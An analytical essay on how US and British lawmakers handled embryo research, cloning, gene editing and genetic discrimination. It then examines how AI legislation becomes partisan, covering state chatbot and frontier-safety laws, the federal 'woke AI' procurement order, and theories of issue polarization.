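On August 9, 2001, Bush announced that the government would fund research on existing embryonic stem cell lines but not on new ones. This let scientists get federal money without the government encouraging anyone to destroy more embryos. A majority in Congress came to think the limit was too strict. Mike Castle, a Delaware Republican, sponsored a bill to fund research on newer lines if they came from unwanted embryos that couples had donated after fertility treatment.

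| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| First bill | 238–194, May 24, 2005 | 63–37, July 18, 2006 |
| Attempt to override Bush's 2006 veto | 235–193, failed | No vote |
| Second bill | 247–176, June 7, 2007 | 63–34, April 11, 2007 |

The first bill waited more than a year for its Senate vote. The majority leader, Bill Frist, brought it to the floor in a package of three bills, each of which needed 60 votes and could not be amended. The second promoted ways of making stem cells without embryos, and the third banned "fetus farming," or starting a pregnancy to harvest tissue. All 100 senators voted for both. Senators who opposed the first bill could therefore still vote for some kind of stem cell research, which may have made them more willing to let the first bill come to a vote.

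Bush signed the fetus farming ban and vetoed the main bill on July 19, 2006. The veto was the first of his presidency, and the House fell 51 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override it. Democrats won both chambers that November and passed a similar bill, which Bush vetoed on June 20, 2007. The House had passed that bill with 247 votes, 35 short of two-thirds of the members voting.

Barack Obama then removed Bush's limit without Congress, through an executive order on March 9, 2009, and NIH issued new rules that July. Donald Trump left the order in place in his first term. By January 2026, NIH had approved 503 stem cell lines for federally funded research.

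That month NIH stopped considering new embryonic stem cell lines for its registry. It said it wanted to find out whether newer methods could replace embryonic cells, and noted that scientists were submitting fewer lines for approval (NIH, 2026). It had added the most recent line in December 2023. The health department's deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, said Americans "deserve better alternatives to human embryonic stem cells," according to NIH. In April the International Society for Stem Cell Research asked the agency to lift the pause, warning that it could disrupt clinical research on serious diseases (Progress Educational Trust, *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*, 2026).

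The pause is only a partial reversal, since scientists can still use all 503 lines. It also matters less than it would have in 2006, because they can now turn ordinary adult cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones.

Policy on fetal tissue has changed more often. The first Trump administration restricted federal funding for fetal tissue research in 2019, Joe Biden restored the funding in 2021, and NIH ended it again in January 2026, according to HealthDay's *NIH ends funding for research using human fetal tissue*. Neither the 2009 stem cell order nor the 2021 fetal tissue change needed a vote in Congress, so both were quick to adopt and easy for a later administration to undo.

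### The Dickey-Wicker amendment

A rider already prohibited the government from paying scientists to destroy embryos, and Obama's order did not change that. The rider followed a long dispute about research on in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body. A federal ethics board concluded in 1979 that such research was acceptable. The government never adopted the board's advice and dissolved the board the next year. Because federal rules still required the board's review, the government could not fund the research until Congress removed the requirement in 1993.

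An NIH panel then recommended funding some embryo research, including the creation of embryos for research under certain conditions. President Bill Clinton ruled out creating them but allowed NIH to plan for research on embryos left over from IVF. In January 1996 Congress stopped those plans with a provision named after two Republicans, Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi. It forbids the health department to spend money on creating embryos for research or on research that destroys them, but privately funded scientists can still do both.

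Congress has put almost the same words in the department's annual spending bill ever since. Both chambers' drafts for fiscal year 2026 kept them, according to *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), a list from ERLC, the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention.

A rider saves floor time because Congress has to pass the spending bill anyway. House rules generally forbid members from writing new policy into such a bill, but they allow limits on how agencies use the money, which is why many riders begin "None of the funds." Staff can copy the previous year's text, and it stays in unless someone takes it out. If each of the 30 renewals since 1996 had needed a separate three-hour House debate, about the length of the 2001 debate on cloning, members would have spent 90 hours debating them.

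Renewing the rider also spares members of Congress a separate vote on embryos. A member who dislikes it has to decide whether opposing it is worth delaying money for cancer research and schools. CBN's *This Key Barrier to Experimenting on America's Youngest Humans*, an opinion article by supporters of the rider, describes the renewals under both parties as a bipartisan consensus. Because members were voting on the whole spending bill, the renewals are fairly weak evidence of consensus and better evidence that neither party thought the rider was worth a budget fight.

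Because nobody has to debate the rider's text again, it can become outdated. Scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, two years after Congress wrote the rider. The health department's lawyers decided that the cells were not embryos, so the government could pay for research on a stem cell line but not for the destruction of the embryo it came from. In August 2010 a federal judge disagreed and blocked the funding that Obama had allowed. An appeals court temporarily restored the funding within weeks and overturned the ruling in April 2011, by two votes to one. Congress could have settled the question by adding one sentence to the rider, but it kept renewing the old wording.

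Riders can also succeed after an ordinary amendment fails. Brownback's 2002 proposal to ban patents on cloned embryos did not pass. In 2004, a rider in a spending act barred the patent office from issuing patents on human organisms, and Congress made that rule permanent in 2011.

### The rider on embryo editing

A second rider stops the FDA from reviewing applications for clinical trials that use embryos with heritable genetic changes. As Cohen and Adashi explain in *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline* (2016), it became law in December 2015 and expires with the spending act that contains it, so Congress has to keep renewing it. Although the rider only limits federal spending, it also blocks private research on pregnancies, because nobody can legally run a trial without going through the FDA.

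In 2019 House members had a rare chance to reconsider the rider. Sanford Bishop, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the FDA's budget, left it out of the draft bill that May. Six months earlier, a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, to worldwide condemnation. On June 4 Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, proposed restoring the ban, and the full committee agreed by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted.

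Several Democrats seemed uncomfortable with both choices. The committee's chair, Nita Lowey of New York, had disliked that Congress first added the rider without debate, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). She thought it belonged with the committees that write health policy, but accepted it anyway. Bishop agreed to keep it as a safeguard until those committees acted.

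Some scientists had asked for a smaller change that would keep the ban on editing but permit mitochondrial replacement, which uses a second woman's egg to prevent certain inherited diseases. Bishop wanted Congress to discuss that too, but said "this appropriations committee markup is not that place," as Scientific American reported in *Congress Revives Ban on Altering the DNA of Human Embryos*. The rider let members avoid a debate they were not ready for. It also gave the health committees little reason to hold one, because the ban remained in force whether or not they acted.

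### Genetic discrimination

Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat, introduced the first bill against genetic discrimination in 1995. People worried that an employer or insurer would turn them away after learning they carried a gene for a disease, so some avoided genetic tests. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which Bush signed on May 21, 2008, bars health insurers from using genetic information to deny coverage or set premiums. It also bars employers with at least 15 workers from using it in decisions such as hiring and firing.

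The bill against genetic discrimination took 13 years to become law despite broad support. The Senate passed versions of it by 95 to 0 in October 2003 and by 98 to 0 in February 2005, and the Bush administration supported it, but House Republican leaders did not bring either version to a vote. Employers' groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, said that genetic discrimination was rare and that the bill would lead to needless lawsuits. Supporters could point to the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railroad, which had secretly tested workers with wrist injuries for a genetic condition and paid $2.2 million in 2002 to settle the case.

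In April 2007, three months after Democrats took control of the House, it passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act by 420 to 3. Nearly all House Republicans voted for the bill, which their leaders had kept from the floor when they held the majority. The House therefore most likely acted when it did because control of its schedule had changed, although genetic tests were also becoming cheaper and more common.

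Senator Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, then delayed the bill for another year by placing a hold on it, a notice that he would object to taking it up quickly. Coburn feared that workers could use the employment rules to sue over health insurance decisions. Senate leaders could have overcome the hold, but that might have taken several days of floor time. The sponsors changed the wording instead. The Senate passed the bill 95 to 0 on April 24, 2008, and the House agreed by 414 to 1 a week later.

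In 2007 some opponents of abortion wanted the bill to cover tests on fetuses and embryos. Its sponsors added a clause that bars discrimination against a pregnant woman based on her fetus's genes, or against people using fertility treatment based on their embryos' genes. Both sides could accept the clause because it protected the parents and did not settle the status of the embryo.

The final law left out life, disability and long-term care insurance. Supporters of a stronger law could accept those gaps because leaving life insurers alone did not mean approving of their practices. Opponents of embryo research, however, thought passing the narrow cloning ban would mean approving of something wrong. That difference helps explain why a partial law was possible on genetic discrimination but not on cloning.

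### Britain's Warnock committee and its regulator

The world's first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to consider what the law should allow. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing authority for fertility treatment and embryo research, and a ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At about 14 days, the first trace of the future spinal column appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee accepted that development is continuous, but thought the public needed a definite limit. Three of its 16 members opposed embryo research altogether.

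MPs at first supported ending embryo research, voting 238 to 66 in February 1985 for a bill to do so from Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist. The private member's bill ran out of time that June after its opponents used delaying tactics, much as the assisted dying bill did four decades later.

The delay gave supporters of research time to organize. Medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority in 1985, which let researchers show they would accept limits. The sociologist Michael Mulkay describes in *The Embryo Research Debate* (1997) how scientists and patients' groups campaigned to change MPs' minds, mainly by stressing the prevention of inherited disease. On April 19, 1990, doctors at Hammersmith Hospital in London reported the first pregnancies after genetic testing of IVF embryos. Four days later the Commons voted 364 to 193 to permit research.

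The government itself introduced the bill that became the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, so the bill did not depend on the Fridays set aside for backbenchers. The government offered two versions of the clause on embryo research, one allowing it and one banning it, and let its MPs vote freely. Members also used the bill to change abortion law, lowering the usual time limit from 28 weeks to 24. Abortion was therefore attached to embryo research in Britain too, but MPs could vote on the two questions separately, and the bill still passed.

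Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, opened in 1991 and decides on individual research projects. In August 2004 it gave a team at Newcastle University permission to clone embryos for research. The United States had no federal ban on such work, but it also had no single body that could approve it. A Harvard group planning similar work with private money had to satisfy eight boards and committees at five institutions, which took more than two and a half years, according to Johnson and Williams.

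Parliament kept the larger decisions for itself. In 2001 it extended the permitted purposes of research to include stem cells, and in February 2015 the Commons approved mitochondrial replacement by 382 votes to 128 after a 90-minute debate. This parliamentary procedure used little floor time, as an American rider does, but MPs voted on the technique itself.

In November 2001 a court ruled that the 1990 Act did not cover embryos made by cloning, which left reproductive cloning legal. Parliament banned it within three weeks. The ban became law on December 4, the day after the US Senate voted 94 to 1 to put off its own cloning debate.

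### Whether the British approach would work elsewhere

The British system has lasted a long time and has approved new techniques without a new act each time. A common objection is that it depended on British politics. *Morality Politics in Western Europe* (Engeli, Green-Pedersen and Larsen, 2012) distinguishes countries whose parties compete over religion from countries where they do not. Britain belongs to the second group. Its main parties had not built their coalitions around abortion, so their leaders lost little by letting members decide for themselves.

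The vote on Powell's bill weakens this objection. MPs later accepted embryo research, but they had not started from a consensus in its favor, and the five years between the two votes seem to have mattered a great deal. Britain's weaker conflict over abortion was probably more important than its free votes. American party leaders have less power over their members than British ones do, so votes in Congress are always somewhat free, yet 90 percent of House Republicans voted for the broad cloning ban.

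An expert committee would not be enough by itself. The American ethics board reached a conclusion about IVF research five years before Britain's Warnock committee reported, but nothing came of it. Britain's government had a secure majority and gave the subject its own time in Parliament, where a minority could not block the result as 41 senators can in the US. A country without those advantages could still copy Britain's licensing authority, but it would probably have to do so before its parties took opposite sides on the issue.

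## How culture-war disputes enter AI bills

Congress's cloning bills became part of the abortion dispute partly because they defined cloning as making an embryo. An AI bill can get drawn into an older dispute in a similar way. Such a bill often starts with a problem on which neither party has a settled position, but its sponsors must choose how to describe the problem and what to do about it. Some of those choices give legislators a familiar reason to vote with their party.

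### How attachment happens

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe four "partisan triggers," or points at which a new issue can call up existing party positions. A bill on software that screens job applicants shows how each one works:

- **Problem definition.** A sponsor could say that applicants do not know software is judging them. If the sponsor says instead that the software discriminates by race, legislators can fall back on what their party already thinks about racial discrimination.
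- **Policy subsystem.** Specialists in labor law, civil rights or technology could all handle the bill, and each group has its own allies and old quarrels.
- **Policy tool.** Telling applicants about the software costs employers little. Audits or fines raise the older question of how far government should regulate business.
- **Stakeholders.** Testimony from a civil rights group or a chamber of commerce tells many legislators which side their party is likely to take. Testimony from a computer scientist usually doesn't.

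These choices affect one another. A sponsor who defines the problem as discrimination will probably attract civil rights groups as witnesses and may need a stronger tool than a notice.

Because AI fits into many policy areas, its advocates have some choice about which one to work in. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping," pursuing a goal in whichever policy subsystem is most politically favorable. It differs from venue shopping, in which advocates choose an institution, such as a court instead of a legislature. Someone promoting a bill on police software could stay in the same legislature and still shop for a subsystem by presenting the bill as a matter of government technology rather than crime.

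### A survey of state legislators

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators a survey about AI. 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

The two parties gave similar answers to general questions. Overall, 96 percent of respondents wanted careful management of AI, and 65 percent said it was better to start regulating now than to wait. The parties differed more on questions that mentioned policing, weapons or formal regulation.

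| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labor | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
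| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |

Immigration had a similar effect. Republicans were much less supportive than Democrats of encouraging skilled technology workers to immigrate, even though both parties were about equally willing to fund AI research.

In ranking whom to listen to, Republicans also placed private companies much higher than Democrats did. But on the social and ethical effects of AI, both parties ranked academics second on average among seven groups.

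The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. A survey this small could easily miss a real ten-point difference, so it is weak evidence that the parties agreed on the general questions. The gaps on policing and weapons are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, although legislators who answer an email about AI may not be typical of their parties. The survey also took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, at a time when many legislators had thought little about AI.

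### Five bills in three states

The survey recorded opinions, so Jacobson and colleagues also studied how legislators voted. They found 19 AI measures that states had enacted between 2019 and 2022, six of which regulated the technology. They left out one from Alabama, grouped the other five into four case studies, and read the votes, testimony and debates for each.

| Bill | Main problem in the debate | What the final bill did | Vote |
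|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Secret software in the courts | Opened records on the software to the public | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Privacy of job applicants | Required notice and consent before AI reviewed interview videos | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias in hiring | Required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small block of Republicans opposed it |
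| Colorado, 2021 | Discrimination in insurance | Required insurers to test their own systems and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Several risks of facial recognition, including racial bias | Paused new purchases by police and public schools | Republicans divided |

The Idaho bill covered software that helps judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, first wanted proof that such software was free from bias. One legislator denied that the bias existed. A lobbyist for defense lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" and said the real injustice was the existing bail system.

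Chaney and his allies then focused on transparency, arguing that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each fact about a defendant. The bill only narrowly got out of committee, but it passed unanimously after Chaney dropped the bias requirement. The final version still placed considerable demands on software companies because it allowed no exception for trade secrets.

Idaho's bail industry helped write the bill. Judges who use such software may release more people without bail, and the companies that insure bail bonds would then lose a lot of business. An established industry that AI threatens can therefore give Republicans a reason to support regulation. A civil liberties lawyer also told the committee about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. This interested some legislators who had opposed the bill, because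 it broadened the subject to government technology in general. That shift is an example of subsystem shopping.

In Illinois, the 2019 bill went through its House committee without debate. A 2021 bill covered employers that relied only on AI to decide whom to interview in person. It required them to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires. The bill had no enforcement provisions, and one Republican supporter called it "dipping our toe in the water," but other Republicans saw it as a burden on small businesses. A committee on cybersecurity and data considered the bill, but treating hiring software as a technology issue evidently did not keep out the dispute over race.

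Among the witnesses in Colorado's 2021 insurance debate, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or wanted major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics took part. In the facial recognition debate a year later, six academics supported the restrictions. The only witnesses opposed represented the security industry and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The state's association of police chiefs favored a pause on new purchases, which probably made it easier for Republicans to vote yes.

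Race appears to explain more of the pattern than the strength of the policy tool does. Colorado's insurance law relied on insurers to test themselves and had no enforcement, yet it divided the parties completely. The stricter facial recognition law won some Republican votes, including from legislators who had strongly opposed the insurance bill. But the two bills also had different witnesses and affected different industries. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which made it less of a crime bill. Five bills are too few to tell which difference mattered most.

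Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law. If arguments about race or policing killed other AI bills, the study leaves out those failures, which would make attaching such disputes to AI bills look less harmful than it is. None of the cases involves abortion or gender.

### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump brought gender and race into federal AI policy with an executive order on July 23, 2025. The order, which appeared as Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. Agencies may buy only models that developers built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

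- **Truth-seeking** means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality** means that a model does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

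The order gives no test for deciding what counts as a dogma. Its only example is DEI, which it describes as including discrimination, the distortion of facts about race or sex, and concepts such as "transgenderism," unconscious bias and systemic racism. It also lists complaints that one model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, and that another's output stated that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

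In practice, the neutrality rule mostly requires disclosure. A company can comply by revealing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model) or its test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works). If an agency ends a contract because the company broke the rules and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the company pays to remove the model. The order does not regulate what companies sell to other customers.

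OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December 11 memo from the White House budget office, gives agencies instructions for carrying out the order. It repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI." Agencies must collect basic documents from a vendor and give users a way to report biased answers. They may also ask the vendor for more, such as results from tests that compare a model's answers to paired political questions. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

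### How agencies have applied the order

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, spent most of 2026 writing a contract clause on AI. MeriTalk reported that a March draft would have let the government run its own tests for ideological content and suspend tools that failed. A stricter draft in June required contractors to ensure that their systems complied, where the March draft had asked them only to make commercial efforts to do so, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

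Technology companies and civil liberties groups objected to the draft clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies objecting (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause, which took effect on October 19, dropped the list of principles and asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still request documents on the principles, which contractors must provide, and can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

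The Pentagon took a different approach the next day. In an October 20 memo, it reminded its buyers that compliance with the order was mandatory and gave them standard contract language for enforcing the principles, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Buyers can adapt the language to the risks of each purchase. The order's effects can therefore vary considerably by agency.

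### Arguments about neutrality

The order's main argument is that the government should not spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Russell Vought, the budget director, presented the rules as a way to increase trust in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Some critics accept part of this argument. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the government should test models for bias, but said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people."

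In August 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other groups asked GSA to remove the principles. They argued that developers could not measure "objectivity" or "historical accuracy" without definitions (EPIC 2026). A government that wrote its own tests for undefined terms could pressure companies to fit their models to its politics. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) had called the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning."

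Hickok (2026) made almost the opposite criticism, that the budget office's memo was too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of contracts that agencies have already signed. Both criticisms could be right, because an official can still use vague, rarely checked rules to punish a particular company.

The two principles could also conflict. If someone asks a federal chatbot why Black applicants are refused mortgages more often, an accurate summary of the research might have to discuss systemic racism, which the order lists as part of DEI. The exception for judgments a user requests would probably protect that answer. It is less clear whether the exception would cover an explanation the model added when the user had asked only for the refusal rates.

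A neutral test would measure whether a model treats opposing political views alike, and the budget office's paired questions could do this. But the order named only DEI as a dogma, which made bias in AI part of an existing argument between the parties. Colorado's insurance bill did much the same from the other side. The order took up no time in Congress, so it is an example of attachment without displacement.

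### Child safety and chatbot laws

Tying an AI bill to an older issue can also help the bill if the parties mostly agree on that issue. Child safety was the clearest example in 2026. After several teenagers who had used chatbots died by suicide, legislators in many states proposed rules for companion chatbots, which hold personal conversations and can imitate a friend or romantic partner.

According to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), 11 states had chatbot laws by June 2026. They included conservative states such as Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska and liberal ones such as California, New York and Oregon. Many of the laws require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and some require repeated reminders during long conversations. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) also describes limits on sexual content, bans on simulated romance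 with children, and rules for responding to users who talk about harming themselves.

Some of these bills passed almost unanimously. Oregon's passed the Senate 26 to 1 and the House 52 to 0, according to Intelligibberish's *78 AI Chatbot Bills in 27 States* (2026). Pennsylvania's Senate passed one 49 to 1, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), but it still needed House approval.

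Washington's bill met more resistance. It passed the state House by 69 to 28, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026). Democrats held 59 of the 98 seats, so at least ten Republicans must have supported it. The bill went beyond disclosure and banned "emotionally manipulative engagement techniques," such as lavishing praise on users to keep them talking. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Arizona's governor vetoed a chatbot bill that year.

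Rules on manipulative design seem harder to pass than rules on the worst harms. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, lists laws in Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska that protect minors from "extreme harms." Bills against manipulative features failed in Kansas, Missouri, Nebraska and New Mexico. Nebraska is the most useful comparison because the same legislators considered both kinds of bill. They also rejected a bill that would have required companies to write child safety plans.

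That fits the pattern in Illinois, where notice to job applicants passed easily and reporting on race did not. But child safety can also support strong rules. New York banned companion chatbots for minors on social media platforms. A California proposal would require age checks, a yearly risk assessment and independent audits. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that versions of it had passed in both chambers by late May.

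### Whether child safety crowds out frontier safety

Frontier safety laws deal with the most capable AI models and the serious harms they might cause. A legislature that spends its time on chatbots for children could neglect frontier safety, or pass a chatbot law and assume it has dealt with AI. Using the word "safety" for both kinds of law makes this easier. Idaho's chatbot law, for example, is called the Conversational AI Safety Act. WashU Law lists six laws under "Safety," but only New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is about frontier models. The other five concern chatbots or mental health.

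Far more states have passed chatbot laws than frontier laws, but that alone does not show that chatbot bills displaced frontier bills. Many legislatures probably had no frontier bill ready to pass. Tech Policy Press suggests another reason for the turn toward child safety: federal efforts to override state AI laws influenced which ones states chose to pass. A December 2025 order from Trump said that a federal law overriding state AI rules should not override child safety rules. Legislators who wanted their laws to survive therefore had a reason to write chatbot bills even if they had time for others.

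Illinois is good evidence against the idea that chatbot bills crowd out frontier safety bills. In 2026 its legislature passed a frontier bill requiring yearly audits by outside experts, the first such requirement in the country (Duball and White, 2026, *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*). Illinois legislators had also introduced several chatbot bills, but the state was not among the 11 with chatbot laws that June, so if either subject displaced the other there, frontier safety displaced chatbots.

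New York worked on both subjects. AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the state weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect, cutting the penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The changes also limited the main rules to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as in California. The matching threshold suggests that New York weakened the act more to align it with California's law than because chatbots had drawn attention away from it.

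Child safety may have helped a law on frontier AI pass in Connecticut. After two broader AI bills failed, the state adopted one that combined rules for frontier developers with rules on chatbots and young people, according to Engine. A legislator who cared little about frontier models could vote for the bill to protect children. But the bill was also narrower than the two that failed, so it might have passed without the chatbot rules. U.S. senators tried a related approach with a package built on the Kids Online Safety Act.

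### What a narrower bill gives up

Sponsors in Idaho and Connecticut won votes partly by leaving things out of their bills, which may then no longer have addressed the harm that some supporters cared about most. Idaho's final law did not require anyone to check whether the software was biased against Black defendants, although concern about that bias was one of the original reasons for the bill.

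Jeff Clayton, the head of the American Bail Coalition, answered that academics could look for bias themselves if the state opened the software to inspection. This is reasonable, but it depends on someone having the time and money to do the work, and on a court or agency acting on the results. The coalition also had a commercial interest in any restriction passing.

Mary Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, argued that a notice requirement might fail to prevent racial discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI. Jacobson and colleagues describe bipartisan support for such rules as a possible "pseudo-consensus," in which Democrats may vote for a notice rule as a step toward stronger regulation while Republicans vote for it to prevent stronger regulation.

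A sponsor's choice between bills depends on how much they value each one and how likely it is to pass, now or in the next session. Suppose a sponsor values a bill with a bias audit at 10 points and a bill that only requires notice at 4. The audit bill has a 30 percent chance of passing now and, if it fails, a 20 percent chance in the next session. Its expected value is 10 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 4.4 points.

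The notice bill has a 90 percent chance of passing. If it fails, the sponsor can try the audit bill in the next session, again with a 20 percent chance. That plan is worth 4 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 3.8 points, not counting the chance to add an audit to the notice law later. The added audit would be worth another 6 points, so the notice bill is the better choice if the chance of adding it is more than about 11 percent. Someone who agreed with Flowers might give the notice bill a negative value and reject it even if that chance were much higher.

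Illinois added its race reporting rule two years after the notice law, which shows that a weak law can lead to a stronger one. Elsewhere, legislators have moved away from broad rules on discrimination. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI systems in 2025, and the state's 2026 law set up a study instead, according to Engine. Colorado passed a general law against algorithmic discrimination but later changed it. New York's Senate still passed a broad bill in 2026 that includes independent audits for discrimination, and sent it to the Assembly.

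Some supporters lose more than others when an AI bill leaves out race and gender. Someone worried about losing control of advanced AI gives up little by leaving them out of a frontier bill, but a sponsor who wants to stop biased hiring would be giving up their bill's main purpose, and might not help to pass what remained.

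## Why some technologies became partisan and others did not

An argument about race or gender can divide legislators over one AI bill while voters pay no attention. AI would become a partisan issue nationally only if ordinary Democrats and Republicans also took different sides and stayed there. That has happened with climate change and Covid vaccines, on which Americans' views depend heavily on party, but not with genetically modified food, on which views have hardly differed by party.

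### How supporters follow their leaders

In *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, Carmines and Stimson (1986) describe how a question for specialists can become part of what a party stands for. Politicians take sides first. Voters then notice, usually through the news, that the parties differ. If they care about the difference, they start to like one party more and the other less, and eventually party membership lines up with opinion on the issue. The process can stall at any point, and many links between an issue and a party are short-lived.

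Carmines and Stimson tested this on racial desegregation, using votes in Congress from 1945 to 1980 and national election surveys. Republicans were the more liberal party on race in 1945, and Democrats were by 1980. The parties in Congress began to switch positions after the 1958 elections, but most voters had not noticed by 1960. When pollsters asked which party was more likely to make sure Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 23 percent said the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans, and 56 percent saw no difference. Voters began to see a clear difference only around 1964.

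That order of events suggests that leaders moved first, but the shift may have begun outside Congress. The political scientist Eric Schickler argued in *Racial Realignment* (2016) that many Northern Democratic voters and state parties supported civil rights by the 1940s, well before the party's national leaders did.

Abortion followed a similar path. In *Abortion*, Adams (1997) analyzed 176 votes in Congress from 1973 to 1994 and found that the parties were only moderately divided in the 1970s. By 1994, more than 80 percent of Democrats were voting for abortion rights and a similar share of Republicans were voting against them. Very few members had changed their minds, so the parties moved apart slowly, as new members replaced those who retired or lost their seats. *Elite-level issue dynamics* (2017) cautions that more party-line voting on an issue may mean only that the issue has merged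 with the parties' other disagreements.

Sorting can happen much faster if voters change their opinions instead of their party. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people. When people learned where the candidates stood on an issue, most adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred rather than switching to the candidate they agreed with.

People probably follow political leaders less when they already hold firm opinions. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that American conservatives doubt global warming largely because of what political leaders say about it, while their doubts about evolution were unrelated to how much political news they followed. Many people learned what to think about evolution from their church or family, but few grew up with a view on atmospheric carbon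 or AI.

### The argument that values come first

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, puts more weight on people's values than on their party. In Kahan's theory of cultural cognition, people tend to accept evidence about a risk when it suits the outlook of the groups they belong to. Kahan and colleagues measure that outlook on two scales, hierarchical to egalitarian and individualist to communitarian. Egalitarian communitarians tend to believe warnings about industry, while hierarchical individualists tend to dismiss them because accepting them would justify restrictions on business.

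Braman, Kahan and colleagues tested the theory on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008). They chose it because most people knew almost nothing about it. In December 2006 they surveyed about 1,850 Americans. About 1,500 read only a short definition. The other 350 also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, such as harm to people who breathe in the particles. Everyone then rated the benefits against the risks on a four-point scale, where a higher score is more favorable to nanotechnology.

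| Group | Read the definition only | Also read about benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |

The extra information did not change the average, but it moved people with opposite values in opposite directions. The shifts were small, though fewer than 200 words of text produced them. The gap between Republicans and Democrats grew from zero to 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that values can divide people over an unfamiliar technology, but much weaker evidence that they would divide along party lines.

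The evidence also counts against the hopeful idea that people would come to like nanotechnology as they learned about it. Among those who already knew something about it, 81 percent thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 47 percent of everyone else. But the same people also worried less about guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease, which knowing about nanotechnology cannot have caused. More likely, an individualist outlook made them both curious about new technology and relaxed about risk.

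When politicians ignore a technology, Kahan's theory predicts that the opinions of people with different values will still diverge as they learn more about it. The leaders-first theory predicts that people will have no reason to divide by party until a politician gives them one.

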